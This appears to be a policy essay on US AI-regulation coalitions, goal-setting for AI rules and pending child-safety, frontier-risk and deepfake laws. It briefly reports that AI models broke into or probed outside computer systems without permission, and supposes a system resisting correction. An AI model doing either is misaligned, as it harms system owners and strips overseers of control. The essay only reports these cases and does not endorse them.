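# Agreeing on what good AI would mean before regulating it: how advocates can build a shared agenda

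## Who wants rules for AI, and what each group is asking for

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how others may use it. In the United States, pressure for these rules comes from many separate groups, including children's charities, civil rights organisations, trade unions, performers, researchers who fear losing control of advanced systems, and activists who distrust the companies that own those systems. These groups often face the same opponents in the technology industry. Most of them started out concerned about a different harm, and their aims only partly overlap.

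The events of 15 September 2026 in Washington are a fair sample of who wants rules for AI and what they want. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon on the same programme. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) presented the pairing as a sign of how AI is upending political alliances. Lawmakers had not agreed on a bill, however, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the proposals in circulation that day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted large developers to publish their plans for handling dangerous models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced systems. Representatives Ted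 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown. Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported the next morning that Senator John Kennedy had also proposed a kill switch, but one controlled by companies rather than the government.

All of these proposals had sponsors, and most had sponsors from both parties, but none seemed to have a critical mass of support. The sponsors differed over the administrative questions of which department should run the tests and who should control the switch. They appear to have left open how anyone would know, ten years on, whether the rules had worked, and what people would have gained from AI by then.

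### The groups and their aims

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide last updated just after the November elections, sorts the field into six factions. The Tech Right wants fast development under one national law. AI Safety fears catastrophe from advanced systems. AI Ethics focuses on bias and discrimination. AI Populists object more to the people who control the technology than to the technology itself. MAGA Populists, who come from President Trump's movement, share much of the AI Populists' distrust of large technology companies. Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

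The guide is useful partly because it shows how the factions use the same words differently. In a September edition, Gage observed that "safety" means extinction risk to the AI Safety faction, bias and discrimination to AI Ethics, and child safety to MAGA, while the Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the firms they regulate. "Accountability" also varies in meaning, from technical evaluations of models for one camp to antitrust cases and subpoenas for another.

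This is one observer's grouping, and others divide the field differently. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps on the right: sceptics, techno-optimists, and a business-minded middle that includes most elected Republicans. Observers also classify the same organisation differently. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI conservative group allied with the Tech Right's network. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* described it at its launch as a coalition for stronger laws on AI and children's online safety, with the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance among its members. Perhaps both labels fit, since a group can want guardrails on chatbots and also back Republicans whom the industry likes. But a planner who relied on either label alone would misjudge whether to approach the alliance.

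Gage's factions also divide some of the groups that a coalition would have to recruit. Parents' organisations, unions and performers have no faction of their own. Sorting groups by what they want gives a more detailed list.

Some advocates, including the Future of Life Institute, focus on **catastrophic risk**, the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm through misuse or loss of human control. For instance, a person could use a model to help build a biological weapon, or a system could pursue its own goals and resist correction. These advocates want rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago is ordinary today. Rules for frontier developers bind only a small number of large companies.

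This camp wants binding rules for those companies now, according to Gage, and wants both parties to own the issue. It is divided between people who would shut down advanced development altogether and people who work with or fund the more cautious laboratories. It has also had trouble persuading the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, had found that existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation had little reason to invent a result so inconvenient to its own cause. But the finding predates September, when several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

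**Civil rights and present harms.** A second group of advocates focuses on the harm they see already coming from software that helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a visit from the police. This group includes the Center for Democracy & Technology. *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) records a post-election discussion of corporate power and other themes between the center's chief executive and leaders from the consumer group Public Citizen and the research institute Data & Society. This camp wants protection from discrimination and surveillance, and it wants companies held accountable for systems in use today. Gage describes it as competing with the catastrophic-risk camp for regulators' attention, and the dispute between the two has left grudges.

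**Children and families.** In AI politics, child safety means protecting minors from harm caused by AI products. The worries include chatbots that act as a friend or lover, designs that keep a child online, and sexual images generated from a child's photograph. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wants companies to check users' ages and to owe them a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The company chooses the steps, and a court or regulator decides afterwards whether they were reasonable. This makes the duty flexible, but it also makes it hard to predict what the duty requires.

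The camp ranges from Fairplay to the conservative family organisations in the Alliance for a Better Future. Some of its natural allies oppose it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, regard compulsory age checks as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet. Gage records that the Center signed a letter opposing the checks alongside Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group it would seldom side with on other issues.

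**Artists and likeness.** SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the Writers Guild of America are fighting over consent and payment when companies train models on their members' work. Performers also object to deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, sound or video of people doing or saying things they did not. The same technique can clone an actor's voice for an advertisement, put a schoolgirl's face on a naked body or show a candidate giving a speech that never took place. The remedies differ, since an actor may be content with a licence and a fee but the girl wants the picture gone. The favoured federal bill on likeness is the NO FAKES Act. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) lists it among the measures under negotiation in June, along with the Kids Online Safety Act, a central bill for children's advocates.

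**Labour.** Unions want people to keep their jobs and stay in charge of decisions at work. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, asked Congress in April to make sure "that the human being is in charge of society", and that the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, has called for a safety driver in every robotaxi. But building workers want the construction jobs that data centres bring, so they resist a moratorium that allies of other unions favour. By Gage's account, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has not brought its members to one position on AI.

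**Populists of left and right.** On the left, the Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, and aims to make the industry's political donations embarrassing to accept. Many in this camp also want to halt construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Gage reports that the reasoning is partly tactical, because a slower buildout would give lawmakers a reason and time to write a broader law.

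On the right, Humans First, chaired by Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, campaigns against data centres in the name of an "America First AI policy". How far it represents the right is disputed. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets disowned it and that sources close to the administration denied it had any influence there. Populists on the left and right do share a concern about who holds power. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (the writer Nathan Sanders, not the senator), argue that the divide between populists and institutionalists explains American AI politics better than one between humans and machines. That explanation fits the data centre protests well, but it fits the parents and performers less well because they object to particular products and would still object if the owners changed.

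AI companies and their investors may have the most vivid idea of good AI of any group. Leading the Future is a political network whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In Gage's summary, it holds that AI means abundance and that regulation protects established firms and helps China. The American Conservative describes that abundance as cures for the worst diseases, fusion power, travel between planets and much faster economic growth. People who believe in this future consider delay itself a harm. But the industry is also divided. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, has given money to support candidates who favour safety rules, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI models.

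### The legal setting

The states have moved first. In September 2026 alone, according to Lau and colleagues, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors and evaluators, thirteen on children's online safety, seven on data centres, and thirteen more on AI, including a ban on letting AI alone decide to fire workers. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and that same month Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take, and that the states may again move faster. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong legislation much more likely than before. Londono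 (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a presidential veto to favour light regulation. Londono has a point, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any new law will need Republican votes or the President's signature, and very probably both.

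Most of the groups above have a stake in preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The Obernolte–Trahan proposal, which appeared in June, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Preemption has drawn opposition from across the political spectrum before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after many people, including Sanders and Bannon, had opposed it. That December the President signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. The order can put pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws, and California was still legislating on AI nine months later.

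A federal law can preempt state rules to different degrees. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, just as the national minimum wage lets states set a higher one, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter rules. Two bills with identical safety provisions can therefore affect a family in California quite differently, because under a ceiling the federal provisions might replace stronger state ones.

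### Negative and positive goals

Nearly everything these groups ask for is a negative goal, meaning one of the form "prevent X". A pure example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The act would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and would pause other advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

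A positive goal has the form "AI should achieve Y". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, came close to one in March 2026 when he spoke of AI's opportunities "to help humanity flourish like never before". If every AI company closed tomorrow, the ban on superintelligence would have succeeded completely, but a positive goal such as helping people flourish through AI would have failed.

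Some goals that sound positive are negative by this test. Tegmark was introducing a declaration of principles that his institute had helped coordinate among conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups (33 principles according to NPR, 34 according to a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn). The signatories ask, under five headings, that people stay in control of AI, that no small group gain too much power through it, that human experience be protected, that individuals keep their freedom to act, and that companies answer for what they build. A world without AI could meet all of these demands. The American Conservative describes the same gap among sceptics on the right. It considers them hampered by the lack of "a clear or coherent positive vision", while techno-optimists can readily state theirs.

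The difference does not separate groups neatly, and the same person can fall on both sides of it. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that Senator Sanders, at a press conference with union leaders, warned of millions thrown out of work. He also granted that AI and robotics might have some positive uses and asked, "How do we use it to improve human life?"

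## Do rules need a stated goal? The argument and the objections

Several scholars think advocates and lawmakers should settle a question like Senator Sanders's before they write rules for AI. Groups in a coalition that took this advice would first agree on a shared goal for the rules they seek, meaning a statement of what AI should do for people. They would then decide what to ask lawmakers to require or forbid.

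In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue most firmly that a society must declare what technology is for before it can steer it. Their answer is human flourishing. The proposal rests on power-sharing liberalism, a theory developed by Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, which holds that a just society needs political equality and wide participation in both government and the economy. In this account, people flourish only if they have autonomy, which includes a share in governing their community as well as freedom from interference. Autonomy also requires an economy that gives people a productive place and some power.

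In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, published in The Gradient, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo, who come from AI rather than philosophy, start from research on wellbeing and find no agreed theory of it. Some philosophers equate wellbeing with pleasure and the absence of suffering, others with getting what one wants, and psychologists have several lists of their own. But Lehman and Ngo find agreement on many of the ingredients, such as close relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and good emotional experiences. They conclude that AI benefits people when it improves their experience of life, now and over decades, and that the long-term benefit depends on healthy institutions such as schools, courts and the press.

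### The argument step by step

The first step in the argument is that people can't judge whether a rule has succeeded without knowing its goal. Suppose a law requires companies to check users' ages before letting them talk to a companion chatbot. An inspector can find out whether a company checks ages, but to find out whether the law worked, someone has to decide whether it was meant to reduce the number of children who talk to chatbots, come to harm, or are lonely. The law could succeed on the first measure and fail on the last. Lehman and Ngo add that a goal is useful here only if it is precise enough for people to translate into code or law. They dismiss phrases like "AI in service of humanity" as empty and impossible to argue with, so this step counts against vague positive goals as well as bare lists of harms.

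A rule that restricts AI also prevents some uses that would have helped someone, and nobody can measure that loss without a view of what counts as help. Allen and colleagues illustrate this with coal mining, which harmed miners, powered growth that improved material security for billions of people, and heated the climate. A regulator who looked only at miners' injuries would have missed both the largest benefit and the largest harm. Companion chatbots raise the same problem on a smaller scale. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Lehman described the fear that a companion app built to meet market demand will tell users whatever makes them feel good without helping them connect with other people. Banning such an app would be a loss if the goal is pleasure, but it may prevent harm if the goal is good relationships.

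The third step is about priorities. A list can include deepfakes, job losses, biased hiring software and engineered pandemics, but it does not show which should get the most money or which legislators should take up first when time is short. According to Allen and colleagues, the familiar principles of privacy, accountability and transparency have the same weakness, because they help protect individuals but give little guidance on risks and opportunities for society as a whole. Lehman and Ngo propose wellbeing as a common measure for comparing these concerns.

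But neither proposal gives a way to weigh different harms against each other, such as how many lost jobs would justify a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Allen and colleagues partly avoid this question by calling the dispute between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones an organisational problem, which governments can solve by giving present harms to existing agencies and emerging capabilities to a new one. This is sensible, but Congress would still need some ranking of the harms to decide how much money each agency gets.

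The last step in the argument is that lists of harms go out of date. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by use. General-purpose models, which have no single use, fitted this scheme badly, and legislators had to write separate rules for them before adopting the Act in 2024. A stated goal can help with cases the drafters did not foresee. Lehman and Ngo use schools as an example. A school can protect the essay by banning AI from it. If its teachers have decided that the purpose of the essay is to develop critical thinking, they can look for other ways to develop it, including some that use AI.

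In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) offer a different kind of reason, based on motivation. They worry that scientists have become so gloomy about AI that they will leave its direction to others, and they cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. They want researchers to point to good uses, such as translation for neglected languages and protein structure prediction, while continuing to reform the industry and resist harmful uses. Their model is climate policy, where many people have argued that the public acts only when it sees a path to a good outcome. They do not show that this approach worked for climate, so their argument is reasonable but more of a hunch than the four steps above.

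### A goal that shaped rules: road deaths in Sweden

In road safety, a stated goal demonstrably changed the rules. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a bill based on Vision Zero, the aim that eventually no one should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The paper *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) explains the reasoning behind the policy, which was developed by experts at the Swedish Road Administration under Claes Tingvall. Zero described the state that the road system should reach, with no set date, and planners were to work back from it.

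The reasoning from the goal to a speed limit is short. Drivers make mistakes, so crashes will go on happening. If no one is to die, then no foreseeable crash may exceed what a human body can tolerate. The violence of a crash depends heavily on speed, because the energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed: at 50 km/h a car carries almost 2.8 times the energy it carries at 30. A planner therefore asks which kinds of crash are possible on a given road and sets the limit at the speed people can survive in the worst of them. Tingvall and Haworth gave these long-term maximums, assuming well-designed cars and seat belts on everyone:

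| Worst crash possible on the road | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Car hits the side of another car at a junction | 50 km/h |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| No side or head-on collision possible | 100 km/h or more |

The planner can meet the standard by lowering the speed or by rebuilding the road so that the worst crash cannot happen. Sweden did both. Eveby and Håkansson (2024), in *Vision Zero*, describe how engineers turned ordinary 13-metre-wide roads into "2+1" roads, which have two lanes one way, one lane the other way and a barrier between them. Only roads with such a barrier or little traffic may now have a limit above 80 km/h. Where cars can hit pedestrians or cyclists, speeds should not exceed 30 km/h.

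The goal also changed what planners counted as success. Tingvall and Haworth point out that a safe junction may have more crashes than a dangerous one, as long as none of them causes lasting harm. In that case, a planner trying to reduce accidents would choose the dangerous junction. The goal also moved responsibility from drivers towards designers. In the mid-1990s, only 40% of the car occupants who died on Swedish roads were wearing seat belts. A working group from government, research and industry concluded that more public education would barely help, and wrote a specification for a seat belt reminder instead. Eveby and Håkansson cite a 2008 study that found 97.5% of people wore seat belts in cars with a reminder, compared with 85.8% in cars without one.

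Speed limits are still politically contested under Vision Zero. The limit for roads without a barrier is 80 km/h, which is 10 km/h above the 1999 table's maximum for roads where cars can collide head-on. The Swedish Transport Administration still wants to lower the limit on more than 11,000 kilometres of urban streets from 50 km/h to 30 or 40.

Road deaths in Sweden have fallen by more than half since 1997. There were 260 in 2013, according to Global Highways' *Continued improvement in Swedish road safety* (2014), and 221 in 2019, when Sweden's rate was the lowest in the European Union, according to the European Commission's *National Road Safety Profile* (2021). Most of the progress came early. The European Transport Safety Council's country page, *Sweden*, gives 208 deaths for 2025, only 6% fewer than in 2019, and the Swedish authorities have said they will struggle to meet their target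 of halving deaths by 2030. It is also hard to say how much of the fall Vision Zero caused, because cars became safer in the same years and deaths fell in other European countries too. The evidence that the goal changed speed limits and road design is much better than the evidence for how many lives it saved.

Vision Zero is a negative goal, and a country with no traffic at all would meet it. It guided planners well because it ranked safety above access to transport and because everyone can recognise a death. According to *Safe System*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), Tingvall later summarised the ranking by saying that Sweden may develop access to transport only within the limits set by safety and the environment. For advocates of a positive vision for AI, the Swedish case supports stating a goal, but it does not show that the goal has to describe the benefits a technology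 should bring.

### What the purpose clause of the EU AI Act decides

Article 1 of the EU AI Act sets out more positive goals than Vision Zero does. The Act's stated purposes are to improve the European single market, promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection), and support innovation. The Act's rules then sort uses of AI by risk. As Allen and colleagues recount, it bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, puts legal requirements on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants' CVs, and leaves most others largely unregulated.

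No one could have worked out from Article 1 how the law would treat CV software. The article's aims include uptake and innovation, which are reasons for light rules, and fundamental rights, which are a reason for strict ones. The phrase "a high level of protection" gives rights some weight, but it sets no threshold at which a program becomes too unfair to use. Legislators decided the question by putting recruitment on the list of high-risk uses, and a different parliament could have left it off without contradicting Article 1.

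Article 1 may decide a close case, because European courts read unclear provisions in light of a law's purpose. It matters less when the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, because another article sets detailed criteria for that, including the size of the likely benefits. Article 1 seems to work mainly as a record of what the negotiating parties cared about, in which industry could find innovation and civil rights groups could find fundamental rights.

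A coalition's shared goal could easily turn out the same way, because it is easy to sign a sentence that mentions every partner's concern. One way to check a draft is to pick a case where two of the concerns it names conflict and ask whether the draft helps decide it. Vision Zero helps when speed conflicts with safety, but Article 1 is mostly no help when innovation conflicts with rights.

### People agree on disasters more easily than on flourishing

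Perhaps a coalition should not try to agree on a positive goal at all. Almost every religion and political creed counts mass death as bad, but people have argued for centuries about what makes a life go well. If a coalition asks its members to define flourishing, the Heritage Foundation and a teachers' union may end up arguing about family, work and God when they could be opposing the same bill. Even *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that supports positive visions, concedes that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster. The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws also supports this view, since the moratorium's opponents agreed on little beyond stopping it.

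The two main proposals for a positive goal illustrate the difficulty, because they conflict. Lehman and Ngo write that democracy matters only for its effect on people's experience, while Allen and colleagues consider a share in self-government part of flourishing. If an AI system ran a town so well that its residents were happy and never voted again, Allen and colleagues would have to call that a failure, and Lehman and Ngo might not.

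One answer is that advocates don't need a theory of wellbeing. Lehman and Ngo point out that humanity has never agreed on one and has pursued wellbeing anyway, using ingredients that most people accept. This helps with some rules. For example, a coalition that agrees children need real friendships has a reason to object to a chatbot that discourages them. It helps less with rules about jobs, because "meaningful work" could justify either keeping a safety driver in a robotaxi or sparing people a dull job.

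The forum post suggests another way around the problem by distinguishing visions of a destination from visions of a process for finding one. In one process vision, groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, no one may impose theirs on others, and anyone may leave. Lehman and Ngo similarly want communities to fit AI systems to their own values. Parties who disagree about the good life could accept such a process, and groups can sometimes agree on a measure without sharing their reasons for it. This kind of process suits schools and chatbots better than superintelligence, because one community's decision to build a dangerous system would affect everyone else.

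Agreement about disasters is also less useful than it seems. The objection is right that a common fear brings people together faster, but it helps them less when they have to choose between remedies. The lawmakers who wanted a kill switch all feared that AI might run out of control, yet they disagreed about who should hold the switch.

### A positive goal may favour fewer rules

Advocates of strict rules have a more tactical worry, which is that once a debate turns to what AI should achieve, those who want less regulation may have the most to say. Daniel Castro accepts much of the argument for a positive goal, and he directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. In *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, he argues that safety should be one goal of AI policy and not the overall objective. He compares AI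 policy to transport policy, which tries to reduce accidents but also to help people and goods move, and says it should likewise manage risks while seeking the broadest possible benefits.

Castro uses this to argue for loosening data protection law, antitrust enforcement, export controls and the professional licensing rules that limit patients' access to AI services. Castro also warns that kill switches would make foreign customers fear losing access. In March, *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (Castro, 2026) praised the administration's framework for favouring the removal of barriers over regulation from "a place of fear". These are fair uses of the argument. If a rule must be justified against the benefits it prevents, some rules will fail, and an advocate who accepts the second step has to accept that result.

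Advocates can dispute how Castro would measure success. He wants a national strategy modelled on the federal broadband plan of 2010, in which officials would pick ten promising sectors, set targets for adopting AI and report to Congress every year. But adoption measures how much people use AI, which may rise while their lives get worse. Castro's own comparison is with health policy, which aims at longer and healthier lives, and nobody would judge that by the number of pills sold. Lehman and Ngo warn that companies that measured clicks built platforms that are very good at keeping people hooked.

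A coalition can also write a limit into its goal, as Sweden did. The goal "AI should improve children's learning" leaves room to trade safety against learning. Adding "without encouraging dependence on a machine for company" restricts that trade before the bargaining begins. Companies would no doubt contest the limit. But a coalition that never says what it hopes AI will do for children leaves the industry to define the benefits, and the industry already has an account of them.

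### A fixed vision may stifle experiment

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that it is reasonable to plan backwards from a good outcome but a mistake to fixate on "one pre-specified outcome". She draws on *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), in which Virginia Postrel divides political outlooks into dynamism, which welcomes constant invention and competition, and stasis, which prizes stability and control. Toner finds a strain of stasis in parts of the AI safety community, for instance in its brief enthusiasm in 2023 for licensing the training of frontier models and in its habit of asking people for their "theory of victory".

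Nobody in 1990 could have accurately described what the internet should do for people, and a law that enforced the best guess of the time would have blocked much of what people later valued. Someone also has to apply the goal, and Allen and colleagues want public officials to make technology companies answer whether their products advance human flourishing. Postrel objects to this arrangement, in which people must justify new ideas to boards and commissions. An official who asked every start-up about human flourishing would probably approve the products that looked familiar.

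Toner still sees reasons to regulate AI. AI could close off an open future if it helped a few people seize power, or if it left humans dead or without control, and Toner counts human agency as part of dynamism. Postrel's criteria for good rules also allow some regulation. Under these criteria, good rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple and general units, support commitments that people can enforce, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for more specific rules within them. Toner thinks that transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and independent audits fit these criteria well.

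The Swedish rules suggest how a firm goal can leave room for invention. They require that crashes be survivable and let engineers choose between a lower speed limit, a barrier, a roundabout or something no one has thought of yet. A goal for AI could likewise name an outcome for people and leave the product to its designers. But the more a coalition broadens its goal to please people like Postrel, the closer it comes to Article 1, which rules out very little. Toner partly admits this and says that "dynamism" may not differ much from other feel-good terms such as "human flourishing", though it makes clearer that freedom brings mess and failure.

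### Waiting for agreement has a price

AI is also changing faster than coalitions usually negotiate. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR on 20 November that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. In the year a coalition might spend agreeing on its goal, the tasks models can do would become a little over three times as long at the older pace and about ten times as long at the newer one.

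These figures mostly cover software tasks, so they do not show how fast deepfakes or harm to children are growing. They matter most to people who fear catastrophe. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites another METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the extra speed to AI doing AI research. People who take these estimates seriously would consider it reckless to spend a year on workshops about flourishing.

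The speed these numbers show is a reason to state a goal as well as to act early. If capabilities change this quickly, a law that lists particular products and harms will go out of date sooner, and lawmakers will need a statement of purpose to guide the revisions.

In practice, people can work out a goal and start making rules at the same time. Sweden took about two years to go from the first work on Vision Zero in 1995 to the vote in parliament. When Tingvall and Haworth advised the Australian state of Victoria, they wrote that political commitment to the vision was desirable but unnecessary in the short term, and that officials could start at once by rating roads for safety. Rules that make AI companies disclose their safety plans or admit outside testers are comparable, since the information would be useful under almost any goal. Measures that are hard to undo deserve more thought about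 purpose. A federal ceiling on state laws is one example, because it would stop states from correcting a mistake Congress made in a hurry.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Rules are possible without a shared goal, though people who call for one sometimes argue as if it were required. The groups behind California's new laws of September 2026 did not first agree on what AI is for. Allen and colleagues could reply that passing separate laws is different from steering a technology. That is true, but a law against cloning an actor's voice protects the actor even if no one is steering the technology.

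The more modest claim that rules are better with a stated goal holds up reasonably well, provided the goal sets priorities and gives people a result they can check. How much a goal adds depends on the rule. A ban on sexual deepfakes of children needs no theory of good AI, because nobody would miss what it forbids. Rules for tutoring software, companion chatbots or frontier models restrict things that many people find useful, and a lawmaker who has no idea of the benefits cannot judge how far those restrictions should go.

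The four steps do not establish that advocates cooperate better if they share a goal. They concern what a lawmaker needs to write a good rule, and a lawmaker could take a goal from a single group or invent one. Allen and colleagues, Lehman and Ngo, and Schneier and Sanders do not compare coalitions with and without a shared goal. The moratorium fight shows that a common opponent is sometimes enough, but the people in that fight wanted only to delete one provision, so they never had to choose among their own demands. A coalition that wants Congress to pass a whole bill will have to decide which provisions to give up, and a shared goal would have to prove useful in making those decisions.

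## Where rules on child safety, catastrophic risk and deepfakes help each other, and where they collide

Partners need to know what each other's rules would do before they can decide which provisions to give up. The factions' different uses of the word "safety" carry over into legal texts. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that a model could satisfy the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and still fail SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, or the reverse. The Blueprint was largely about discrimination and everyday failures, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and enormous financial losses. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, thinks that broad meetings on AI make little progress partly because people mix up different kinds of risk, and suggests separating the risks before looking for consensus.

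Child safety, catastrophic risk and deepfakes suit this exercise well because lawmakers have passed or drafted detailed rules on all three. Advocates can therefore compare legal texts instead of slogans.

### Five questions about each issue

| | Children and chatbots | Catastrophic risk | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | A particular child, and the family | Potentially thousands of people who never used the product | The person shown, and sometimes people whom the fake deceives |
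| Who has to obey the rule? | App makers and platforms | A few developers of frontier models | People who post fakes, and the platforms that carry them |
| When does the rule act? | When a user signs up, and during use | Before release, and soon after an incident | Mostly after someone has published the fake |
| What counts as proof of harm? | Chat logs, medical records, studies of many users | Test results and near misses | The image or recording, and the lack of consent |
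| Who enforces it? | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in California, the injured user | State attorneys general and, in New York, a new office | Prosecutors, the Federal Trade Commission and, under one bill, the person shown |

The three groups differ most in the proof they can offer, and this affects how each argues. The victim of a deepfake can show the fake itself. Parents usually have chat logs, but a company can reply that the child was already unwell. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. That sequence alone does not prove to a court what caused her death. People who fear a catastrophe cannot point to one that has happened, so they rely on laboratory tests and near misses. A test score may not move a legislator the way a grieving parent does.

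A coalition can use the answers about who must obey to see which companies it will face. Google could fall under all three columns, since it trains frontier models, offers a chatbot and owns YouTube. A small company that rents a model from a larger one and sells it as a virtual girlfriend falls mainly under the first column, and rules for frontier developers would barely affect it.

### What the laws and bills require

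Senator Hawley's GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions. The version the U.S. Congress printed in May 2026 defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional exchange, which it may do by showing affection, discussing feelings that users disclose, or posing as a character or a sentient being. Companies would have to freeze each existing companion account until its user proved to be an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is a machine. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexual talk or urges them to harm themselves or others. The revised text raised the maximum civil fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation and dropped a requirement to repeat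 the disclosure every 30 minutes. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is a milder law on the same products. It allows minors to use companion chatbots, but at least every three hours operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators also need a procedure for conversations about suicide, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Users injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

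The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is aimed more at social media. It would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The version introduced in 2025 would also make the largest platforms publish yearly reports based on an independent audit. The House version, the KIDS Act, would require only "reasonable policies" against a list of harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and would add parental controls for chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The House used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill had 11 votes to spare.

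A Senate committee then approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), leaving the two chambers to settle their differences. The committee advanced four child-safety proposals, including measures on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any federal bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again.

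The two main state laws on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, regulate companies more than products. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put most of their duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and, before releasing a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

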